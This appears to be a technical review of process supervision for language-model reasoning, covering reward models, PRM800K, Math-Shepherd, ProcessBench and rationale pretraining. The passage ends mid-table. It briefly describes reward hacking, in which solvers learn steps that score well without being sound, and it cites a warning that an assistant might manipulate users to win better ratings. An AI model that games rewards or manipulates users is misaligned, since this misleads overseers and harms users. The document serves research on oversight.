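# Process supervision and rationale pretraining: does step-level feedback generalise across reasoning tasks?

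## What is process supervision, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

Process supervision is a method of training and steering language models by giving feedback on each step of their written reasoning. Outcome supervision, the cheaper alternative, gives feedback only on the final answer. Both apply to models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model that writes the steps and the answer is called the solver. Most work on process supervision has used mathematics, because a person or a program can judge with some confidence whether a mathematical step is right. It is less certain whether the benefits extend to law, medicine or ordinary reasoning, and the answer depends partly on what kind of generalisation is meant.

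Feedback on the final answer and feedback on each step can differ for the same solution, as a short word problem shows. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one solver's attempt, picked as a bad case. The solver correctly multiplied three by two to get six masks a day. It then multiplied six by two to get the right answer, 12, but the reason it wrote for that step, that "there are 2 days in a day", is nonsense.

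Outcome supervision marks this solution as correct and gives no other feedback. Process supervision marks the first step as good and the second as bad, and each of these marks is called a step label. Between the two multiplications, the solver should have written something like "he uses six masks on each of two days, so double the six". A short statement like this, which gives the reasoning that leads from one piece of text to the next, is called a rationale. Most writing leaves out such statements because readers fill them in, and an unstated rationale is called an implicit rationale.

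Solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps, though estimates of how often vary widely. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found this in 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions whose steps people have labelled. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a much higher share, 50–69%, but counts only correct answers, which came from three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Its figure also depends on the paper's own reasoning score with a cut-off at 0.8, and a more lenient cut-off would lower it.

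The causes differ too. Lee and colleagues treat their cases as recoveries, in which the solver goes wrong, corrects itself and finishes properly. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a less benign case, in which the reasoning does not connect but a correct answer follows. When the solvers had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was often still among the most likely candidates, especially on the problems with disconnected reasoning. The paper attributes much of this to answers memorised in training. Neither form of feedback is right in every case, because a strict step label would penalise a sound recovery and an outcome label would reward a recalled answer with a worthless derivation.

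### Scoring steps and choosing among solutions

People cannot label every solution that a solver produces, so researchers train further models to predict the labels. An outcome reward model (ORM) reads the full chain of thought, but it learns from labels of final answers and gives the whole solution one score. A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. Reward models of either type that write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict are called generative verifiers.

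A step score can measure whether a step is correct or how likely a solver is to reach the right answer from it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark whether each step was correct and reasonable, and trained a process reward model (PRM) to predict those marks. Other researchers have a solver finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, also define the score as a chance of success. Unlike correctness, the chance of success depends on which solver continues from the step.

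The most common use of these scores is to choose among finished solutions. The solver writes N solutions to the same problem. Best-of-N keeps the solution with the highest score. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer and doesn't use a reward model. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and takes the answer with the highest total. The three methods can give different answers. Suppose six attempts at the face-mask problem produce the answer 6 three times, with scores of 0.2 each, the answer 12 twice, with scores of 0.6 each, and the answer 24 once, with a score of 0.9. Majority voting returns 6 and best-of-N returns 24. Weighted majority voting returns 12, because its total is 1.2, compared with 0.9 for 24 and 0.6 for 6.

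A PRM scores each step of a solution, but the selection rule needs one score for the whole solution, so the step scores must first be combined. For example, solution A might have step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, while solution B has 0.7 for every step.

| Way of combining step scores | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.70 | A |
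| Product | 0.324 | 0.343 | B |
| Last step only | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |

Under the minimum, a solution scores only as well as its weakest step. Under the average, two strong steps can make up for a doubtful one, which is a strange way to score a proof but may be reasonable for an argument from several independent considerations. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used, represents the probability that every step is correct, and they noted that it slightly disfavours long solutions. For example, eleven steps at 0.9 each give 0.31, which is below solution B's 0.34, even though each of the eleven looks safer than any step in B.

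In practice the choice has mattered less than the example suggests. Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum, each with two ways of treating ambiguous steps. All four variants solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of 500 test problems, a difference of four problems. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports its best results with the minimum on questions from many subjects, and Lee and colleagues found the minimum slightly ahead.

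A program can also use step scores to guide a solution while the solver is still writing it. In beam search, the solver might propose 16 opening steps; the program keeps the four that the PRM scores highest, samples four continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. An ORM is less suited to this because its training labels concern complete solutions. However, selecting after each step does not always improve results. When Uesato and colleagues tried it in early experiments, final-answer error was one to two percentage points higher than when they selected among whole solutions.

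The other main use of step feedback is to train the solver. Uesato and colleagues had their solver propose 96 candidates for each step, kept the one with the highest PRM score and continued from there to the end of the solution. They then trained the solver to imitate the resulting solutions and repeated the cycle. A more direct method is reinforcement learning, with the step scores as rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) traces this use to Math-Shepherd, a 2023 system that scored steps without human labels. A mistaken score does more harm in training than in selection, where it spoils only one choice, because training on it changes the solver. The solver may then come to produce steps that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

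### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is improvement on tasks, subjects or solvers that the supervision did not cover. It matters for human oversight of AI systems because step labels are scarcest where answers are hardest to check. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems whose final answers a program can grade. For open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides 1,860 labelled steps from 200 solutions, intended for testing rather than training. Lee and colleagues point out that step labels cost more in law and medicine than in mathematics because the annotators must be specialists. If training on cheap labels transferred to such fields, people could check reasoning there without labelling it all themselves.

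Researchers use "generalisation" or "out-of-distribution" performance to mean at least four different things. The weakest form is transfer to new problems in the same subject. A PRM trained on step labels for some algebra problems should be able to score solutions to other algebra problems. If it cannot, it has learned the particular problems it was trained on rather than how to check steps.

Transfer to harder problems is more demanding. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained ORMs and PRMs on easier tasks, then used them to rank solutions, or to train a solver, on harder tasks without human supervision. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several PRMs locate the first wrong step, using F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with right answers and accuracy on solutions with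 wrong ones. A PRM trained on Lightman's labels scored 68.2 on grade-school problems, 62.6 on MATH, 50.7 on olympiad problems and 44.3 on Omni-MATH, another collection of very hard problems. Its step labels came from MATH, yet it did better on the grade-school problems, so difficulty apparently mattered more in that comparison than whether the problems came from the training benchmark. Longer solutions and unfamiliar topics may also contribute to the lower scores on harder problems.

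A reward model may also meet solutions by a different solver. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one number puzzle: GPT-4o worked by analysis and calculation, a large Qwen model set up equations, and a small Qwen model listed cases and got it wrong. Labels on one model's solutions may therefore say little about another's habits. When step scores estimate a chance of success, there is a further problem, which Qiao and colleagues set out by splitting the PRM's error into two parts:

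PRM score − new solver's success rate = (PRM score − labelling solver's success rate) + (labelling solver's success rate − new solver's success rate)

The first bracket is ordinary prediction error, which better training can shrink. The second remains even if the PRM is perfect. Suppose the solver that generated the labels finishes correctly from a certain step 80% of the time, and a weaker solver does so 30% of the time. A perfect PRM outputs 0.8, which is 0.5 too high for the weaker solver. Qiao and colleagues checked for this in problems that combine text and images. They had a two-billion-parameter solver finish each partial solution 16 times, then compared its success rate with the PRM's scores. The scores were too high on a familiar set of problems, and even more so on an unfamiliar one.

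A reward model can also be trained on a weaker solver's solutions and then used to judge a stronger solver's. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports that such models could still help select among the stronger solver's solutions, but with smaller gains and some reward hacking.

When people ask whether process supervision works outside mathematics, most mean transfer to a different subject. A new subject changes both the form of the reasoning and the knowledge needed to check it. For example, checking a step in a contract dispute requires some knowledge of law. The unit of feedback may also change. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that call software tools, the PRM scores the process of using a tool. Many general models and PRMs had trouble exceeding 55% average accuracy on it, and the paper concludes that training on mathematics or web navigation does not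 transfer directly.

Many experiments mix these four. Lightman and colleagues tested "out-of-distribution generalization" on recent American school examinations and competitions. The calculus questions were new problems in the PRM's own subject, the chemistry and physics questions came from neighbouring subjects, and the same model wrote all the solutions. The test therefore measures generalisation to new problems and neighbouring subjects, but not to a new solver. Similarly, if a PRM trained on one model's algebra does badly on another model's legal reasoning, either the new subject or the new solver could be the cause.

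### What a fair test needs

The test data must differ from the training data in the respect being studied, and ideally in no other. To test on new problems, the experimenter needs problems that neither the reward model nor the solver was trained on, since a solver can reproduce answers from its training data. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 MATH test problems into their training set and kept 500 for evaluation, but they could not rule out that the solver had been trained on online copies of some of those 500. This was less likely for their exam questions, which were released after the solver's training data had been compiled. To test on harder problems, the experimenter withholds labels for problems above some level of difficulty. To test on a new solver, the experimenter keeps the same problems but has a different solver write the solutions. To test on a new subject, the experimenter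 leaves that whole subject out of training.

Zeng and colleagues trained a PRM on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and tested it on other questions from the same benchmark. The two sets had subjects in common but no questions, and in the main test the same solver wrote the solutions for both. Good results there show that the PRM transfers to new problems in subjects it was trained on, such as law or biology, but not whether it would work in a subject with no labels.

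A fair test also needs majority voting as a baseline, because voting over many solutions improves accuracy a great deal even without a reward model. With a prompted solver, Uesato and colleagues measured an error rate of 77.7% on grade-school problems from a single attempt. Majority voting over 96 attempts reduced it to 41.5%, and adding an ORM reduced it to 27.8%. Comparing only with the single attempt would attribute the whole 50-point fall to the reward model, when voting alone accounts for 36 points. A reward model can even do worse than voting. On Lightman's 45 calculus questions, the ORM chose correctly 68.9% of the time and majority voting 80.0%. That gap is only five questions, which is too few to prove much. Voting requires short answers that a program can match with one another. Essays and proofs have no simple equivalent, so claims of transfer to such tasks are harder to test.

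Finally, the methods should use equal computation. Lee and colleagues measured about 0.0005 seconds per solution for both an ORM and a PRM that output their scores directly. Their generative ORM took 0.0571 seconds and their generative PRM took 0.0306, roughly 114 and 61 times as long. Majority voting could use that time to sample more solutions, so comparing methods at the same N favours the slower verifier.

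### Two meanings of rationale pretraining

Rationales could substitute for step labels where those labels are scarce, because ordinary text contains many implicit rationales. Rationale pretraining means training a model on a large collection of rationales before using it on particular tasks. The term covers two designs. In one, used by RATIONALYST (2024), the trained model is a separate supervisor that guides an unchanged solver. In the other, the solver itself learns from the rationales and then works without a supervisor.

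Uesato and colleagues tried a narrower version of the solver design, with training and test problems of the same kind. They trained one solver on solutions written by people and another with the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method Zelikman and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2022. In this method, the solver writes its own solutions and trains on those that reach the right answer. The face-mask solution came from a solver trained this way. Its nonsensical middle step would have passed the filter because the filter checks only the answer.

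The two designs need different controls. An experiment on a supervisor should compare it with majority voting over the same solver's answers and test it on solvers whose solutions it was not trained on. An experiment on a solver trained on rationales should compare it with an identical solver given the same amount of further training on text without rationales. Otherwise, a gain on new tasks might come from the extra training alone.

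## Where do step labels come from, and what did they achieve in mathematics?

The first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision got its feedback on steps from people. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. All their solvers started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. One learned from outcomes alone by the Self-Taught Reasoner method, starting from five worked examples and then training on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate the full solutions people had written for the dataset, which counts as process supervision because it shows the solver every step. Each human solution contained hundreds of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while an answer needed at most four.

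The team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the solver answers incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. A program can measure final-answer error, but people had to check the reasoning, which they did for 200 solutions with correct answers per model.

| What the solver trained on | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
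|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | Voting weighted by an ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Voting weighted by an ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Voting weighted by a PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions with the best ORM scores | Voting weighted by an ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

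With the same selection method, the two kinds of training came within two percentage points of each other on final answers but were eight points apart on reasoning. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so a solver that trains only on right answers also drops most of its bad steps. It keeps those that don't make the answer wrong, such as the claim that there are two days in a day.

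The last row of the table is more surprising, because that solver made few reasoning errors with almost no human feedback on steps. Its ORM was trained only on final answers. Yet Uesato and colleagues found that an ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, and with outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspected that the ORM had learned to check steps because this is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warned that this might not happen outside mathematics. For example, an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users, and an outcome label would then reward the manipulative step.

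The experiment is weaker evidence about PRMs. The PRM learned from 1,560 labelled solutions, and it beat the ORM by less than one point on both measures. The reasoning errors are also uncertain. The PRM's figure of 3.5% would be 0.5% if both raters had to object to a step, and 6.5% if one objection were enough. The PRM's scores did help to identify doubtful answers. When the solver declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. In a small transfer test on pre-algebra problems from MATH, every solver got between 60% and 70% of the problems wrong, with no pattern by type of supervision.

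### PRM800K

Six months later Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger solver based on GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. Their labellers went through each solution in order, marking a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and easy to verify but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the right final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. For most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, candidates had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains roughly 800,000 labels after filtering.

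For labelling, the team looked for solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct. In a smaller experiment, each label collected this way was about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

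For the main test, the solver generated 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 held-out MATH problems. The solution with the highest PRM score was right for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM beat both at every number of solutions per problem, and its lead grew as that number rose.

This comparison was confounded because the ORM had trained on different solutions, and about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers. They labelled one set of solutions in three ways and trained a small reward model on each set of labels. The first model learned from a label on each step up to the first mistake; the second from a single label per solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step; and the third from a check of the final answer. Step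 labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and the large PRM's whole-solution labels beat the final-answer check.

The ORM therefore did worse partly because an answer check marks solutions as good even when they reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The whole-solution labels from the large PRM avoid that problem but still did worse than step labels. Lightman and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to step labels showing where the mistakes are. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks a solution as wrong, and much more from one that locates the mistake. They also thought this result was compatible with the earlier tie, because in their data a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

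The same large reward models then chose among 100 solutions to each question from recent American examinations:

| Examination | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
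| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

This is one of the earliest results on transfer, and it favours the PRM in every row. But most of the PRM's lead over voting comes from mathematics. Of the roughly 27 extra questions it got right, 17 are from the AMC competitions, which resemble the training problems. In chemistry and physics together, the PRM got 87 of 105 questions right and voting got 80. A lead of seven questions is encouraging, but it cannot establish that step checking learned from mathematics works in other sciences. Lightman and colleagues claimed only that the PRM could cope with a modest shift from its training problems.

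### Labels from repeated completion

Few research groups could pay for 800,000 human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a procedure that needs only a solver and a problem whose answer is known. To label a step, a program cuts the solution off just after it and has a model write several endings. It then compares the answer at the end of each one with the known answer. The step's score is

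completions that reach the known answer ÷ completions sampled

If 6 of 8 completions from a step reach the known answer, the step's soft label is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does, so the same step gets a 1. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and trained their PRM on the hard labels.

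They also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand as a check. With four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time. More completions made the agreement worse, because a step gets a positive label if any completion reaches the right answer, and each extra attempt is another chance to do so from a bad step. If a solver has a 10% chance of recovering from a certain mistake, that mistake will get a positive label 34% of the time with four completions and 57% of the time with eight.

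Soft labels avoid this problem but are imprecise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that a second batch of completions could give a different count. For a step with a true success rate of 0.75, a batch of eight contains exactly six successes 31% of the time, and five or fewer 32% of the time.

The PRM nevertheless worked well for choosing answers. DeepSeek-67B, an open model, wrote 256 solutions to each of Lightman's 500 test problems. The PRM chose a correct answer for 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. The gap was wider with solutions from LLaMA2-70B, where the scores were 44.5%, 40.4% and 39.4% respectively. The PRM also beat one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Wang and colleagues suggested that this was because their dataset was four times as large and because the human labels were for GPT-4's solutions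 rather than those of the open models in the test.

One side experiment matters for transfer. Removing the problems that the 160 steps came from from the training data of the model that wrote the completions made its labels clearly worse. Completion labels are thus most reliable on problems the model was trained on, where supervision is needed least.

### A correct step or a promising one?

Human labels mark whether a step is correct, while completion labels estimate one model's chance of success from that step, so the two can disagree even when neither contains an error. In the face-mask solution, a person rejects the step about two days in a day, but the step already contains the correct answer, 12, so nearly every completion from it would end in 12 and its score would be close to 1. Conversely, a sound first step in an olympiad problem that the model cannot solve scores 0 because no completion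 succeeds.

The two kinds of label would agree under a strict definition of correctness. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) noted that earlier work had never formally defined a correct step, and proposed two axioms: a solution made up of correct steps always reaches the right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step never does. A step is then correct exactly when at least one successful solution contains it, which is what the hard label is meant to detect. The face-mask solution breaks the second axiom, as does every solution in which the solver makes a mistake and then fixes it.

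Completion labels are also close to outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict, after each step, whether that solution would end in the right answer, which amounts to a completion label based on a single completion. Math-Shepherd samples several completions, but its labels still come only from comparing final answers. It therefore needs problems with a known answer that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice option. Mathematics has many such problems, but a legal opinion or a treatment plan usually has no such answer.

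A third source of labels is a general language model that reads the problem and the solution and judges whether each step is correct, as a human labeller does. This method doesn't require a known answer, so researchers have also used model-written labels to train PRMs for many subjects at once. However, the labels can be no better than the model's grasp of the subject.

### How much noise do completion labels contain?

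Best-of-N checks only the final answer, so it cannot show which step labels are better. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests step checking directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or declared the whole solution correct. The model being tested must do the same. Its F1 score balances accuracy on faulty and sound solutions, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

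Half of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench reach the right answer, but 521 of those 1,700 (31%) contain a mistake. (The 15.3% that Lee and colleagues gave is the same 521 as a share of all 3,400.) The share of right-answer solutions with a mistake was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A right answer was therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning on the hardest problems, yet completion labels rely only on right answers.

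Human labels have limits too, because annotators often disagree about where the first error is. Although the annotators had reference solutions, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of up to five annotators agreed on the first error. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three annotators had all agreed only 47.8% of the time.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared all three sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on labels from each source, starting from the same seven-billion-parameter model, and tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on choosing among eight solutions. They averaged the results of the second test over seven sets of problems.

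| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Completion (the team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judging model (the team's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the team's own data, completion labels looked best for choosing answers and worst for finding mistakes. Human labels did best on ProcessBench with the fewest solutions, all of them to MATH problems, but their source, PRM800K, also differs from the other datasets in its problems and solver. The middle two rows give the cleanest comparison because both use the same solutions. Between them, the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher than completion labels on ProcessBench. None of the four PRMs matched majority voting, which chose the right answer 66.2% of the time.

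Completion labels did harm mainly on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the team's completion labels scored 74.0, ahead of those trained on human labels (68.2) and a judge's labels (60.9). On Omni-MATH it scored 19.8, partly because it found mistakes in almost half of the error-free solutions. This would be expected if the model writing the completions often failed to finish hard problems from correct steps, so that those steps got negative labels. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data had the opposite problem on Omni-MATH, accepting 95.0% of the error-free solutions but locating the mistake in only 4.0% of the faulty ones.

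A tolerant PRM can still do well at best-of-N, because accepting a bad solution with a right answer doesn't lower its score there. Zhang and colleagues found that several public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so these PRMs were largely checking answers rather than steps. PRMs trained on completion labels also chose better when solutions were ranked by the last step's score than by the product of all the step scores. That fits what the labels measure, since the chance of success at the last step already reflects the earlier steps.

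When Zhang and colleagues required more than one successful completion to label a step correct, results worsened as the requirement rose. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies problems that combine text and images, however, found that steps with only a few lucky completions behave like mislabelled ones and harm training. Both findings can be true, because a stricter cut-off removes some correct labels that were due to luck but also marks sound steps as wrong when they are merely hard to continue from.

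Combining two sources of labels did help. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the labels from completions and those from a judging model marked the same step as the first mistake. This left only about 40% of the data, but a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. They used this filter to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with seven billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

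The larger version also reproduced the pattern from 2022, in which good step labels made little difference to choosing answers but a large difference to detecting bad reasoning. It chose the right answer among eight solutions 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an ORM of the same size, but the ORM scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends reporting a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy.

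### Step checking in 2026

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as a baseline for their own PRM in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) rewards steps that move a model towards the known answer. It reports higher F1 on ProcessBench than completion labels, but it shares their main restriction, which is that the answer must be known in advance.

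Gan and colleagues addressed a gap in PRM800K, whose labellers stopped at the first mistake and so recorded nothing about later repairs. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks reasoning which was valid until then, and that it repairs reasoning which was not. The chance that the reasoning is valid after a step is

(chance valid before × (1 − break)) + (chance invalid before × repair)

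Suppose the chance is 0.9 when the solver makes a mistake, and the PRM gives that step a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. The chance falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the next step corrects the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.7, the chance rises to about 0.75. Because each value depends on the one before, a label on the final answer also trains the estimates for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues could therefore use only a fifth of PRM800K and add three solutions with outcome labels for each one with step labels. On average, their PRM did 5.6% better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at guiding beam search and 2.1% better as a source of rewards for training a solver. It also starts from a newer base model, which may account for part of the gain.

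General models have become strong competitors to specialised PRMs. In the original ProcessBench tests, Zheng and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, to find the first mistake in each solution. It scored 87.9, almost ten points more than the best Qwen PRM scored a month later. A model that reasons at length before it judges may not need a large set of step labels to check competition mathematics. ProcessBench also leaves little room to measure further progress.

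Full proofs are a harder test, and specialised training still helps there. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded written analyses that agreed with those of experts. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. On held-out proofs it scored 82.1 on the paper's own version of F1, well ahead of GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting.

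## How can rationales mined from ordinary text be used to supervise reasoning?

Every source of step labels is hard to extend beyond mathematics. In *RATIONALYST*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without step labels. They trained a model to write out the implicit rationales in a text, then used its rationales to steer a solver.

Language models learn by predicting text such as "The road was icy, so she took the train", which leaves out that ice makes driving dangerous. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models therefore learn to skip steps. In a long problem, a skipped step can lead to a mistake. A second model trained to state the missing steps could suggest, at each point, what reasoning should come next.

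The premise is plausible but not certain. A solver may infer an unstated link internally, in which case writing it down would add little. Ordinary text may also contain fewer useful rationales than the method needs, and the extraction results give some evidence about this.

### Extracting candidate rationales

Most of the rationales came from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of web pages, computer code, scientific papers and other text. Much of it contains little reasoning, so the team first looked for documents that resembled reasoning problems. They used a small model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings of training examples from several reasoning benchmarks. They kept documents under 2,000 tokens whose cosine similarity to that average was above 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in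 the same direction. This left about 323,000 documents.

The team later tested the supervisor on the benchmarks in that average. The selection of training text didn't use the test questions, but it favoured documents that resemble the test tasks. This matters for any claim that the supervisor transfers to new tasks.

The rest came from two reasoning datasets, the GSM8K training set and ECQA. GSM8K contains the grade-school word problems that Uesato and colleagues had used, and ECQA contains commonsense multiple-choice questions with written explanations. Both already include worked reasoning, so the rationales only had to fill the gaps between the existing sentences.

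The team then asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, to copy out each text and insert rationales that would help to predict what came next. In one of the examples in the prompt, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and loses two more on Wednesday. The original solution starts with the subtraction, 58 − 23 = 35. The example adds a sentence before it stating that the first task is to calculate how many balls were left after Tuesday. In a commonsense example, the added sentence suggests checking whether the other answer choices relate to the word "item" in the question.

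These rationales are closer to plans than to explanations. They describe the next operation without carrying it out, which suits a supervisor that must guide a step before it is written. The example for the Pile is less convincing. It comes from the end of a medical paper, which lists who drafted the manuscript and who treated the patient. The inserted rationales predict that more roles will follow and that a statement of final approval is likely. They would help a model predict the text, but they involve little reasoning.

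### Measuring whether a rationale helps

Many of the proposed rationales were useless, so the team needed a way to filter them without people reading them all. They adapted a filter from *Toolformer*, in which Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model insert calls to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, into ordinary text. For example, in a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, had passed a test, the model inserted a request to divide 400 by 1,400 just before the percentage. A program ran the calculation and got 0.29. Schick and colleagues kept a call only if the call and its result made the following text easier to predict by at least a set amount.

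Jiang and colleagues put a rationale in place of the tool call. To test one, a program has the language model predict the following text twice, once with the rationale and once without it. It measures the difficulty of prediction by a loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual tokens lower probabilities. Tokens close to the rationale count most, and each later token counts 0.9 times as much as the one before:

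weighted loss = −(log p₁ + 0.9 × log p₂ + 0.81 × log p₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token after the rationale, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. The logarithms are natural ones. The likelihood gain is the reduction in this loss:

likelihood gain = weighted loss without the rationale − weighted loss with it

The filter keeps a rationale if its gain reaches a threshold. (The sign in the formula printed in *RATIONALYST* is inconsistent, but the filter makes sense only if a helpful rationale lowers the loss.)

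Suppose three tokens follow a rationale. The model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without the rationale, and 0.5 each with it.

| Token | Weight | Probability without rationale | Loss without | Probability with rationale | Loss with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
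| Total | | | 3.25 | | 1.88 |

The gain before rounding is 1.38, which is above the threshold of 1.2 for GSM8K, so the filter would keep this rationale. The probability of the three tokens together rises about fourfold, from 0.03 to 0.125.

An improvement counts for less the later it comes. If the same improvement came ten tokens later, each weight would be about a third as large and the gain would be 0.48, too low to pass. In a long passage, the first seven tokens carry more than half of the total weight. The filter therefore favours rationales about the next step over those that set out a strategy for the whole problem.

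Schick and colleagues used steeper weights, which reached zero after five tokens and added up to one. With those weights, the gain in the example would be only 0.44, so the thresholds in the two papers are not comparable. Schick and colleagues also required a tool call to beat both the plain text and the call without its result, since a question can itself hint at what comes next. The rationale filter is less strict, comparing only with the plain text. A similar control for rationales might insert an empty sentence, such as "let us think about the next step", to see how much of the gain comes from the content.

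The tool experiments give some reason to trust the general method. On three sets of factual statements with a missing ending, the model trained on filtered calls beat the best comparison model of its size by 5.2 to 18.6 points. One comparison model had trained on the same text without the calls, so the extra training alone did not explain the improvement. However, the model trained with calls consulted a separate question-answering system in 98.1% of cases. The filter had selected insertions that brought in outside information, whereas a model writing a rationale has only the text and its own knowledge.

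### What the filter kept

The table gives the yield from each source. The numbers kept are calculated from the published percentages, so they are approximate.

| Source | Documents | Rationales proposed | Share kept | Rationales kept | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 17,566 | 19.5% | 3,400 | 1.2 |
| ECQA | 7,600 | 19,669 | 57.6% | 11,300 | 0.5 |
| Pile: StackExchange | 21,800 | 113,600 | 29.8% | 33,900 | 0 |
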